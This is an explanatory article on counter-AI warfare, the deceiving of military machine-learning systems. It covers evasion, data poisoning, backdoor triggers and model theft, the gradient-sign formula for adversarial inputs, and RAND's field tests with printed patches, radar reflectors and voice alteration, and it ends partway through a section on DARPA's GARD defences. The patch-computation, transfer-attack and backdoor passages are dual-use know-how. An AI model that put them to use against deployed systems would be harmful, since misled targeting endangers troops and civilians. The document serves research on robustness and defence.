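# Counter-AI Warfare: Military Research on Deceiving Enemy Machine-Learning Systems

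## What it means to attack an enemy's machine learning

Counter-AI is action meant to make an opponent's artificial intelligence (AI) system err, slow down or lose its users' trust. The usual target is machine learning, the method behind most current AI. To build a program that recognizes tanks, engineers give it many labelled pictures rather than written rules, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. The trained program is called a model. Because a model's abilities come from examples, it can fail in ways its builders did not foresee, and an opponent can search for those failures.

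The term "counter-AI" is new, and people use it loosely. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes "counter-AI warfare" as the Chinese army's name for teaching troops to mislead enemy models. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues for breaking adversaries' AI rather than building the best AI. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* also applies the term to protecting one's own systems. Protection is a different activity with different incentives, so the offensive sense is more useful.

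### What armed forces use AI for

The best-documented current system is the US military's Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon initiative that began in 2017. News reports often confuse Maven with the Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines "Maven" as the whole programme, including the models that recognise targets. The Smart System is the platform people use to work with output from those models and from many other sources (179 in the version that US Central Command used in 2024).

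In rough outline, computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user picks one, and the platform lists the weapons that can reach it and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

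*Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Maven was in every US regional command by March 2026. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that in September one Pentagon official put the number of users at over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January, and another credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. Those figures measure speed and reach, not accuracy. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. More important for an opponent, CSIS cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000. With so few people involved, a model's mistake is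 more likely to go unnoticed.

Navigation is a second use. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes drones that work out their position without GPS by comparing the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. Models also support decisions away from the front by forecasting demand for ammunition or the enemy's likely next move. Besides the United States, the states adopting AI decision support include Russia, China and Israel (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026, *The Data Is the Target*).

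People rarely try hard to deceive most civilian models, but enemies will try hard to deceive military ones. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, points out that commanders most want to send machines into enemy-held territory, because it is the most dangerous for soldiers, and that the enemy also has the most control there over what the machines' sensors pick up.

### A test to separate counter-AI from older methods

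Armies were deceiving each other's equipment long before it contained any AI. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), a study of the law on anti-AI countermeasures, lists smokescreens against laser-guided bombs, thermal camouflage against infrared cameras, jammers against radar and GPS, and hacking. All of these can also harm an AI system, as can bombing a data centre, which Chinese military writers include in counter-AI. A definition based on aim alone therefore includes nearly everything. American sources also blur these methods together. In 2019 a US defence official told a conference that his side was "attacking the autonomy, not just the platform", which Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* explained as hacking, jamming and deception.

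An attack is counter-AI in the strict sense if it works only because a model learned from data. In most cases, that means the same act would not have fooled a human observer or a plain sensor. An act that would have fooled them is an older form of deception, even when it also fools an AI system. Kwik draws nearly the same line. He sets aside viruses and cyber interference, which work against any software, and keeps misleading inputs and corrupted training data as "uniquely AI".

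In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle with a specially computed surface pattern. Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with around 90% certainty, even as they turned it over, though a person would still see a turtle. Putting a similar pattern on a vehicle's roof is counter-AI, while ordinary camouflage is not, because it breaks up an outline for the human eye. Ordinary paint can also be used for counter-AI. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, three US Army researchers writing for the Modern War Institute, imagine an army whose model has learned to recognise tanks from pictures of desert-coloured ones, and an enemy that repaints its tanks in woodland colours. They compare this to camouflage, but a green tank on sand stands out to a human, so the repainting counts as counter-AI even though it involves no mathematics.

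An inflatable tank, by contrast, would fool a pilot at altitude or an analyst with a photograph as well as the model. Defense One mentions a Chinese firm that sells full-scale inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and describes an exercise in the Gobi Desert in which decoy guns and false signatures drew fire from a force with AI-assisted targeting. That force lost more than half of its fire units after their shots revealed their positions. Human gunners might have fired at the same decoys, so the account doesn't show that the AI made the difference, although people often cite it as an example of counter-AI.

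Jamming a radio link also fails the test, since it cuts off a drone with a human pilot just as well. If anything, jamming works less well against AI. Kunertova notes that it can reach autonomous platforms only if they communicate with one another, and a drone that steers by its own camera may have no link to jam. This is a large part of why armies are interested in attacking the model itself.

Altering training data meets the test, because a plain sensor has no training data and a person looking through the altered pictures would see vehicles, perhaps with an odd mark on them. Kwik compares the model to soldiers whose instructors told them always to rush to the middle of any red-carpeted room. The soldiers would ask why, but a model learns the rule along with everything else. The break-in that plants the data may be ordinary hacking, but the data's later effect on the model is not. The Modern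 War Institute article likens poisoning to the phantom army that the Allies invented in 1944 to mislead German planners about the invasion of Normandy. The two are alike only in purpose, because the phantom army fooled people.

Some researchers think the distinction matters little. Kunertova argues that military AI creates no vulnerabilities new in kind compared with existing cyber risks, only graver consequences. The experts she consulted expected enemies to blind sensors, feed models confusing information, damage undersea cables and spy on suppliers, and they rated the human user as the weakest component. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, likewise found that cheaper methods without any AI-specific trick often work better. Both points seem right as forecasts, since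 strict counter-AI will probably be a small share of what an enemy does to an AI system. But it exploits weaknesses in the model itself, which better passwords and shielded cables do not fix.

### Evasion, poisoning and theft

An **evasion attack** changes what a trained model sees so that it gives a wrong output. The turtle and the green tank are both examples. The attacker doesn't need access to the enemy's computers and only has to change something in front of the sensor. The methods can be simple. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) cites a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 evasion attempts, in which the attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images.

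**Data poisoning** happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that it makes mistakes later. In an example from Starck and his co-authors, a country suspects that its rival is photographing its armoured vehicles to train a model, so it paints a red star on every vehicle likely to be under surveillance. The model learns to associate red stars with enemy armour. When war comes, the country removes the stars so that the model misses its vehicles. It could then paint red stars on civilian vehicles so that the model reports those as armour. The plan relies on two big assumptions, that the doctored pictures reach the rival's training set and that nobody there removes them.

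A **backdoor** is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. An attacker usually plants it by poisoning and later activates it with something like evasion. NIST notes that it is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later input. Kwik cites an experiment on a model that read handwritten digits. After poisoning, the model answered "8" to any digit whenever a single extra pixel appeared in the bottom right corner of the image, and worked normally otherwise. Backdoors are hard to find because ordinary testing will hardly ever include the trigger. If an army runs a fleet of drones on one compromised model, the same trigger works on all of them.

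**Model theft** gives the attacker a copy of the model, or something close to one, for preparing other attacks, but causes no errors itself. An army could extract the model from a captured drone. It could also send different vehicles past an enemy sensor and note which ones provoke a reaction, until it can predict how the sensor will react to others. According to the Modern War Institute article, this kind of reverse engineering takes time and equipment. A related technique, inference, recovers facts about the training data, and could reveal a secret weapon if the enemy's model was trained on pictures of it.

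Only a few of these attacks are meant to slow a system down. NIST describes "energy-latency" attacks, which interfere with a model's speed and power use without affecting its accuracy.

### The arithmetic of evasion

It is not obvious why a pattern that means nothing to a person should overturn a model's answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation, along with a one-line recipe:

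x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, which for a picture is the list of its pixel values, and x' is the altered input. L is the loss (written as J in the paper), a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The function "sign" replaces each of these numbers with +1 if brightening the pixel raises the loss and −1 if darkening it does. The amount by which each pixel changes is ε (epsilon).

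The attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would make the model's answer worse, then changes every pixel in that direction by the same small amount. Unlike training, which adjusts the model's weights to reduce its loss (a measure of error), the attack changes only the picture and aims to increase the loss.

A simple model shows the effect. Its input is a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, 10,000 in all, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results to get a score, and reports a tank if the score is above zero. Suppose a photograph of a tank scores 1.2. An attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so all 10,000 together lower it by 2. The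 score falls to −0.8, and the model no longer reports a tank. On the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image, 0.02 is about five steps, so no single change is visible.

If random noise of the same strength moved each pixel up or down, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.02 (0.0002 times the square root of 10,000), a hundredth of what the attack achieves. This is why a model can cope with snow or a dirty lens and still fail on a computed pattern. In general, the attack moves the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels, so with more pixels the attacker can move the score further without making the change more visible.

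The method is exact for linear models like this one. Goodfellow and his co-authors tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used a much larger ε for this test, 0.25, but they say people can still read the altered digits without difficulty.

Modern image models are deep networks, which are not linear, but the three authors argued that such networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in random directions, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The recipe still works on deep networks. The example of the 10,000 pixels shows how invisible changes can add up, but it doesn't settle why deep networks in particular are so easy to mislead.

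The recipe is also hard to use in practice because it edits pixels, and an army can rarely edit the pixels in an enemy's camera. It would have to be inside the enemy's network already, and as Zhang and colleagues observe, from there it could do far more destructive things. In the field, it has to change the object itself with paint, stickers or reflective material. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed to mislead an image-recognition model. Patches tend to be large and colourful, and they have to keep working across distances, viewing angles and changes of light. Anyone standing near a truck with a patch on it would notice the patch and still recognise the truck.

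### What the attacker has to know

Computing ∇L requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them and knows everything else about the target makes a **white-box** attack, while one with no knowledge of the target makes a **black-box** attack. NIST uses the second term more broadly, to include an attacker who can submit inputs and read the answers, and it reports that recent methods usually succeed with fewer than 1,000 such queries. An attacker could send that many to an online service in an afternoon, but an enemy's targeting system does not accept outside queries, and driving a tank past it a thousand times instead would be impractical.

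Black-box attacks are realistic in war because of **transfer**, the success of an attack built on one model against a different model. The attacker collects pictures, trains a substitute model, computes a pattern with full knowledge of that substitute, and then uses the pattern against the real target. This often works, apparently because models that learn the same task draw the line between "tank" and "no tank" in similar places. How often it works depends partly on how vulnerable the target is and partly on how complex the substitute is.

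Real opponents will mostly fall between the two extremes. They may know a model's design but not its weights, or have similar pictures but not the design. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. An army that adapts a publicly available model makes the enemy's guess easier, since the enemy can start from the same model.

### Hiding and decoys

A detection model can make two kinds of error. A **false negative** is a failure to detect a tank that is there, and a **false positive** is the detection of a tank that isn't. An attacker who wants to hide something needs false negatives, while one who wants to use decoys needs false positives.

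An attacker can use false positives for several purposes. Zhang and colleagues describe destroying trust in an AI system by flooding the enemy with false positives until the analysts who check each detection run out of time and have to ignore the system. Kwik adds that an attacker might want the enemy's weapons to fire on the enemy's own troops, or might not care what they hit as long as they miss the real target. He also describes an attacker making a system detect dozens of civilians who don't exist, so that a weapon programmed to spare civilians doesn't fire.

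Fooling the model is enough to hide something, but a decoy must also fool the people who check what the model flags. In a system like Maven, people review the flagged images, but there are far too many others for them to review. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Anything the model misses will therefore go unseen. If a computed pattern makes a barn register as a tank, however, a person will look at the image and see a barn, and the enemy loses only a minute. A good inflatable tank fools both the model and the person, so the old methods produce better decoys as long as someone checks.

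Hiding also tends to last longer. Zhang and colleagues point out that once a defender has discovered an attack, protecting the model against that example is often trivial, and a software update can go out within hours. Discovering the attack is slower and depends on luck and on how often somebody makes spot checks. If the defender strikes a rubber tank, the next drone can film the scraps of rubber, but if the model misses a vehicle, there is no record that anything went wrong.

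## RAND's attempt to hide a vehicle from AI

Few researchers have published attempts to hide a real vehicle from an AI system watching from the air. Zhang and colleagues did so for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. They finished the research in August 2021, and RAND published it in December 2022. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects are possible in theory but mostly impractical in the field, and found that cheaper methods often work better. The research is five years old, and both the models and the attacks have changed since.

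In the study's scenario, a US force searches for one valuable enemy asset using cameras, radar and intercepted radio traffic. AI searches each feed, another program combines the detections, and people review only what the software flags. The enemy can change only physical things. Most of the experiments made deception easier than it would be in this scenario, by giving the enemy full knowledge of the model or letting it insert its changes digitally. A failed attack in those experiments is therefore stronger evidence than a successful one.

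### What secrecy about the model is worth

The first experiment measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the enemy's model. The team trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as cars, ships and dogs. The classifier labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The team then attacked it using the method of Goodfellow and his co-authors and varied what the attacker knew.

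| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and the model's design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten equally common classes would be correct 10% of the time. The black-box attacker caused most of the accuracy loss that the white-box attacker did, and complete secrecy kept the defender's accuracy only ten percentage points higher.

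That probably overstates how well an attacker would do. The team suspected that CIFAR-10's pictures are so alike that the attacker's substitute model closely matched the target. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. An army that has to guess what pictures its enemy collected, and with which cameras, would have a worse match.

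Two defences reduced accuracy. One split the training data among three models and kept two of them in reserve in case the enemy stole the first. Each model was then trained on only a third of the data, and its accuracy under the black-box attack was 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model. The other defence scrambled each picture's pixels in a secret order before the model processed it. This made the attacks less effective but cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

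### The Jeep in the desert

For the field test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in Kern County, California, while a hired photographer followed it with a drone. The team put printed patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a technical paper on the same test, describes 22 videos, most shot from 400 feet (about 120 metres).

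The team targeted three versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that draws a box around each object and labels it. They adapted one version to satellite images, one to pictures taken from aircraft and one to earlier drone footage of a Humvee. None had a category for Jeeps, and the satellite version often labeled the Jeep a building. But without patches, all three drew a box around the Jeep in most frames.

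To compute a patch, the team inserted it digitally into a picture, randomly varied its rotation, size, position and brightness, and then adjusted its colours to increase the detector's loss. They repeated this thousands of times with different pictures to try to produce a pattern that works from many viewpoints. The finished patches reduced detection to nearly zero for all three models when inserted digitally.

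The printed patches did much worse. They interfered with detection when the drone flew low, but above roughly 100 feet (30 metres) the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. Even at 100 feet, the patches did not hide the Jeep. In the examples printed in the report, the detectors registered two objects instead of one. Glare, dust and trees also changed how the patches looked on camera.

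The report on this test describes an effect that fades with height, while the technical paper's summary calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". The report gives no success rate for the printed patches, and Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evaluations were qualitative. The digital test used pictures from the datasets the models had trained on, so the desert test changed both the surroundings and the medium, and it is unclear how much of the failure came from each.

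The camera's height matters because it determines how many pixels cover the patch. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated a decal 2 metres wide on vehicle roofs, seen from almost directly above. Against a model that labels every pixel of a picture, the decal succeeded 69% of the time from 19–30 metres, 18% from 30–40 metres and 4% from 50–63 metres. The decal is about 57 pixels wide in the simulated camera's picture from 25 metres, but it would be less than 7 pixels wide in a satellite picture where each pixel covers 30 centimetres.

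Zhang and colleagues thought that an attacker facing distant surveillance aircraft would need patches at least the size of a football field. The size needed depends on the camera as much as on the distance, since a longer lens puts more pixels on the patch. To span 57 pixels in the satellite picture, a patch would have to be about 17 metres wide, which is much smaller than a football field but longer than a tank. No vehicle could carry a patch that size, but it could protect a parked vehicle or a building.

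### Once every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argued that even an excellent patch would fail against video. If a patch hid a moving vehicle in 99% of frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would still find the vehicle in 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 frames per second, or once every 3.3 seconds. They considered that enough for a clever program to track it. In a note to the report, they state that the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely.

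A patch that fails in 1% of frames fails in 0.3 frames per second on average, however the failures are spread. But the spread affects how long the vehicle can stay hidden. If the failures are independent, the chance of escaping detection for a whole minute (1,800 frames) is 0.99 to the power of 1,800, or about one in 70 million.

Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same picture, with the same angle, light and distance. Suppose the view changes enough to matter only every five seconds, and the patch either works or fails in all 150 frames in between. A minute then contains 12 independent trials, and the vehicle's chance of staying hidden throughout is 0.99^12, or 89%. The patch fails about once every eight minutes, for five seconds at a time.

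The five seconds are only an illustration, but there is some evidence that failures cluster this way. Shrestha and colleagues photographed model vehicles with and without a printed decal. The decal lowered the detector's confidence by about 0.01 or less from six of seven camera positions, and by 0.15 from the seventh. The researchers calculated their margins of error by vehicle rather than by picture, because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent.

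Clustering helps the defender as well as the side that is hiding. A tracking program might discard a single detection as noise, but it would not discard 150 in a row. The defender can also make the view change faster by circling or changing height. So RAND's argument is sound for a drone that keeps moving and watches for a long time, but much weaker for one that passes over once. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) suggests that software could also check for odd changes in the detector's response from one frame to the next, which a patch may cause even if it works frame by frame.

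### Radar reflectors and retraining

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works at night and in any weather, but only trained analysts can read the images, so automating their interpretation is attractive.

The team ran this experiment entirely on computers. They trained a detector to find and name ten types of military vehicle, using radar images of the vehicles pasted onto larger radar scenes. Then they simulated a corner reflector, a cheap device of three metal plates at right angles that sends radar pulses back towards their source. A reflector a foot wide can reflect as strongly as an object of 500 square metres and so show up as a bright spot.

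The researchers scored the detector by **mean average precision**. A detection counts as correct only if both the box and the name are right. The calculation ranks the model's detections of each vehicle type from most to least confident. At each point in the list, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the real vehicles found so far. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and the final score is its mean over all vehicle types. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that the model found 57% of the vehicles.

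The detector scored 57% on clean images and 32% with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. The team then retrained the detector on images with reflectors on the vehicles, and its score recovered to 56%.

This is the study's best evidence that a defender can use training to defeat an attack once somebody has seen it, but the conditions were ideal for the defender. It knew about the trick, could generate as many examples as it wanted, and faced the reflector in the same position again. In their technical paper, Hartnett and colleagues are less optimistic in general, writing that a defender can devise a defence against any given attack, but the attacker can then switch to a newer one.

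In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) describe a program that searches for positions and angles of several reflectors, on and around a vehicle, that mislead a classifier from any radar viewing direction. Four reflectors fooled a classifier 69.1% of the time in a white-box simulation. This weakens RAND's objection that the side in hiding cannot control the enemy's viewing angle. But the attack changes the vehicle's label rather than hiding the vehicle, and Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has yet physically demonstrated any attack of this kind on SAR recognition.

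The two teams disagree about whether the bright spots matter. Zhang and colleagues think that reflectors would draw attention to the vehicle and prompt the defender to send a camera. Lemeire and colleagues reply that SAR images are so difficult for people to read that an attack on them barely needs to be subtle. The answer depends on how often somebody checks. Zhang and colleagues also considered transmitters that inject false echoes into the radar. Because these could fool people as well as software, the team saw no reason for an attacker who has one to use a pattern that fools only the AI.

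### Disguising a voice

In the last experiment, the enemy sends voice messages that its own people must understand, while trying to stop the listening software from recognising the speaker. The team used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and a public speaker-identification model, which was right 82% of the time on average.

The sophisticated attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018, uses full knowledge of the target model to compute static too faint for people to notice, then adds it to a recording. In the team's own trial, a transcription program produced "continue forward" from a recording in which a listener would hear "we plan on retreating". Against speaker identification, the attack lowered accuracy only to 70%. Turning down the volume lowered it to 75%, and adding ordinary static lowered it to 56%. Reducing the sampling rate, the number of times per second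 that the sound is measured, was the most effective method and lowered accuracy to 32%. Cutting the rate by just 10% did significant damage, and the human ear doesn't notice the change.

The comparison was unfair to the sophisticated attack, because Carlini and Wagner designed it to fool transcription, and the RAND team confirmed that it can succeed every time at that task. Zhang and colleagues mention a later attack, FAKEBOB, that targets speaker recognition itself and needs only to query the model. It succeeded in 70–100% of tests through the air, but those tests took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. The team's own radio trial showed little, because static on the link ruined the transcription of both altered and unaltered recordings.

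Lowering the sampling rate requires no knowledge of the model, but it is still counter-AI in the strict sense because a person hears the same voice. The defender can easily counter it by converting every recording to the same low rate and training a single model on them. The simple methods are also easier to detect. When the team plotted the statistical features of the recordings, the slowed, quietened and noisy ones formed separate groups, while those with the computed static were much harder to pick out.

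### Combining sensors

Each experiment attacked a single kind of sensor. Zhang and colleagues expected sensor fusion, which combines several kinds of sensor, to defeat most such attacks, because a printed pattern on a roof doesn't affect radar. They didn't test this, but they did examine an accident that shows how fusion can go wrong.

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and laser ranging. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, its software reclassified her at least six times and each time discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. A majority vote among the sensors would not have saved her, because two of the three failed to identify her correctly. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a program that combines sensor data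 keep one list of objects and match each new detection to it, even if the object's label has changed.

An army also has to decide how to handle conflicting results from its sensors. If the system flags anything that a single sensor detects, hiding becomes very hard, but the enemy can flood the system with false alarms by fooling one sensor. Requiring two sensors to detect the same object reduces false alarms but makes hiding easier.

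Since RAND's study, researchers have built patches that work against visible-light and infrared cameras at once. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a real car with a patch about 1.2 metres square on top. The patch's colours affect how warm it looks to an infrared camera, and a program predicts that effect while computing the pattern. Detectors that combined visible and infrared images missed the car from several angles and against several backgrounds, though the effect varied with physical conditions and this part of the evaluation was qualitative. *MEC-Patch* (2026) describes a method with the same goal for use against drone imagery, which selects materials from a library of metals, polymers and coatings with known colours and heat emission.

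Visible and infrared cameras are easy to fool together because both image an object's surface. Radar responds to shape and material, so one patch is less likely to fool both a camera and a radar. Systems that combine the two can still be attacked. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of five fusion programs for cars against eight attacks on the camera and three on the radar, which found vulnerabilities in how the programs combine the two sensors. RAND's advice to use several sensors still makes sense, but the benefit depends on how different the sensors are and how well the software handles conflicts between their readings.

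### The verdict five years on

RAND's conclusion applies only to hiding. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work, and most of the evidence on decoys now comes from the war in Ukraine. They also used small or public models, and Hartnett and colleagues say they can make no claims about models carefully optimised for a specific setting. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, still regarded the battlefield risk as unknown. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees with RAND that academic attacks may fail in real situations, but it cites RAND's study as evidence, so it is not independent confirmation.

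RAND's claim that simpler methods are cheaper had the least support. The report gives no prices and describes no flights over an ordinary camouflage net. Only the audio experiment compares simple methods with a computed one. Later researchers filled part of this gap by testing computed patches against plain objects of the same size, and their results mostly support RAND's position.

Woo and Lee digitally added patches to aerial pictures of cars. A computed patch on the roof cut their detector's mean average precision from 56% to 6%, but a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, so nearly three-quarters of the drop came from simply covering the roof. The computed patch had a larger advantage in reducing the detector's confidence, which fell by an average of 73%, against 29% for the random pattern. Shrestha and colleagues ran a similar comparison in simulation with four detectors. Their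 computed decals made the detectors miss only 3–7% of vehicles, and an ordinary decal of the same size accounted for between half and nine-tenths of those misses.

Patches can affect a detector from above RAND's 30-metre height limit. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches on three real cars and filmed them from 40 metres up in a building and from a drone at 60 metres. The roof patches lowered the detector's confidence by 25% to 80%, depending on the car and the light. Woo and Lee reprint these physical results and add no new flights.

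The main difference may be preparation. Du and colleagues had full knowledge of the detector, as RAND's team did, but they also computed their patches from pictures of the same street and car park where they later used them. A force defending a fixed site could do the same by flying a drone over its own position. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, printable patterns computed for individual pictures made the model miss the vehicle in all 24 pictures they tried. A single pattern meant to work for every vehicle and height, which an army on the move would need, succeeded in 42% of the same pictures.

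Physical tests since then have mostly been small. Shrestha and colleagues printed a decal for two die-cast toy vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match real flights. In the height range they had simulated, the decal failed in all 21 pairs of photographs. A decal with a true success rate of 13.3% would fail 21 times in a row 5% of the time (0.867 to the power of 21), so they treat 13.3% as an upper bound. That does not rule out the 12.1% they had predicted from simulation, and they warn against applying the bound to full-size vehicles outdoors. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also uses 1:24 scale model cars for its "real-world" test. The more impressive results in this field may be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some of the published attacks they tried and suspected that the original papers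 had picked favourable examples.

The evidence against RAND's verdict is strongest in infrared. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports that cold patches with smooth shapes hid people from infrared detectors in 92.59% of physical trials, and that the same patch design worked across different people and scenes. It tested pedestrian detectors, so the figure is weak evidence about hot engines seen from a drone. *AdvDyn* (2026) reports that its computed patch had a 41% higher success rate against infrared detectors than a plain black patch of the same size. But it also found that size and contrast mattered most, and an army can increase both without computation.

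The cost comparison also changes if the computed pattern replaces the camouflage that an army would put on its uniforms and vehicles anyway, since a different pattern need not cost more to print. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) proposes patterns that mislead detectors while staying close to normal military designs and using a limited set of colours, because many earlier patterns were conspicuous or hard to make with real pigments. *VFACamou* (2026) aims for clothing that deceives both drone-mounted detectors and human observers. If such patterns work outdoors, armies will be able to use the same pattern against both.

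## GARD: DARPA's open programme to make AI harder to deceive

While RAND's team was testing attacks, DARPA was paying universities and companies to work on defences. Its programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), ran from 2019 to 2024. Robustness is a model's ability to stay accurate when someone tries to mislead it.

In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first programme manager, Hava Siegelmann, said the field had "rushed ahead" and paid little attention to the weaknesses of machine learning. The agency's example was an altered stop sign that a person could still read but a self-driving car's software took for a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes an arms race that defenders were losing. Researchers would publish a defence against one attack, others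 would publish a way around it, and pessimism was growing among them.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against whole classes of attack, and a testbed for comparing them. It would not fund defences against single attacks. The company that built the testbed could not also build defences, so no team would evaluate its own work. Teams worked on still images and on either audio or video. They could use only published attacks, and DARPA excluded military systems and data because this was basic research. Those restrictions made it easier to work in the open, but they also meant GARD would not measure how well a system like Maven resists attack.

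Bruce Draper, a computer-vision professor, replaced Siegelmann shortly before the work began. He said in the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *How to secure AI systems* that GARD had 15 partners. Universities developed most of the defences. DARPA's *GARD* page credits the public tools to IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, the research organisation MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies. Intel Labs and Georgia Tech also submitted defences and published their code.

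DARPA's main score for a defence was the share of lost accuracy that it restored:

score = (M − P) / (N − P)

N is the model's accuracy without an attack, P is its accuracy under attack with no defence, and M is its accuracy under attack with the defence. The small classifier in RAND's secrecy experiment labelled 73% of pictures correctly without an attack and 8% under a white-box attack. A defence that raised its accuracy under attack to 60% would score (60 − 8) / (73 − 8) = 0.8. A second score divided the same gain by the gain from an existing defence. If the existing defence reached 34%, the new one would score 52 / 26 = 2.

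For images, DARPA wanted the first score to rise from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.95 in the last, and the second from 1.3 to 3. For sound and video, it wanted the second score to reach 100. A defence can hardly restore more than all the lost accuracy, so a score of 100 is possible only if the older method restores about 1% of it or less. DARPA was in effect assuming that existing defences for sound and video barely worked. Neither score measures how much a defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack, though DARPA planned to consider errors, computing time and energy separately.

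### Cleaning the input

The simplest defence leaves the model unchanged and processes the picture before it reaches the model. JPEG compression, the usual way to shrink photographs, discards fine detail, which may include an invisible computed pattern. Other filters smooth the areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they often do inside a patch.

Smoothing a picture to remove an attack may also remove detail the model needs. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) reports a test of one smoothing filter, LGS, on a detector for self-driving cars. The filter raised the detector's mean average precision from 0.22 to 0.30 under attack, but lowered it from 0.46 to 0.38 on clean pictures. It also slowed the system from 63 frames a second to 35. The gain and the loss in precision are both 0.08, so if all errors matter equally,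 the filter is worth using only when more than half of the pictures contain an attack.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training reduces a model's loss on the pictures as they are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within a set limit:

minimise over w the average of [ maximum of L(w, x + δ) over all δ no larger than ε ]

Here w stands for the weights, x for a picture, δ for the attacker's change to it and ε for the limit on that change. The training program takes a batch of pictures, computes an attack on each one using the current weights, and adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the attacked pictures. Then it computes new attacks, because the old ones were designed for the previous weights. RAND's retraining against radar reflectors was simpler, since the reflectors stayed the same throughout.

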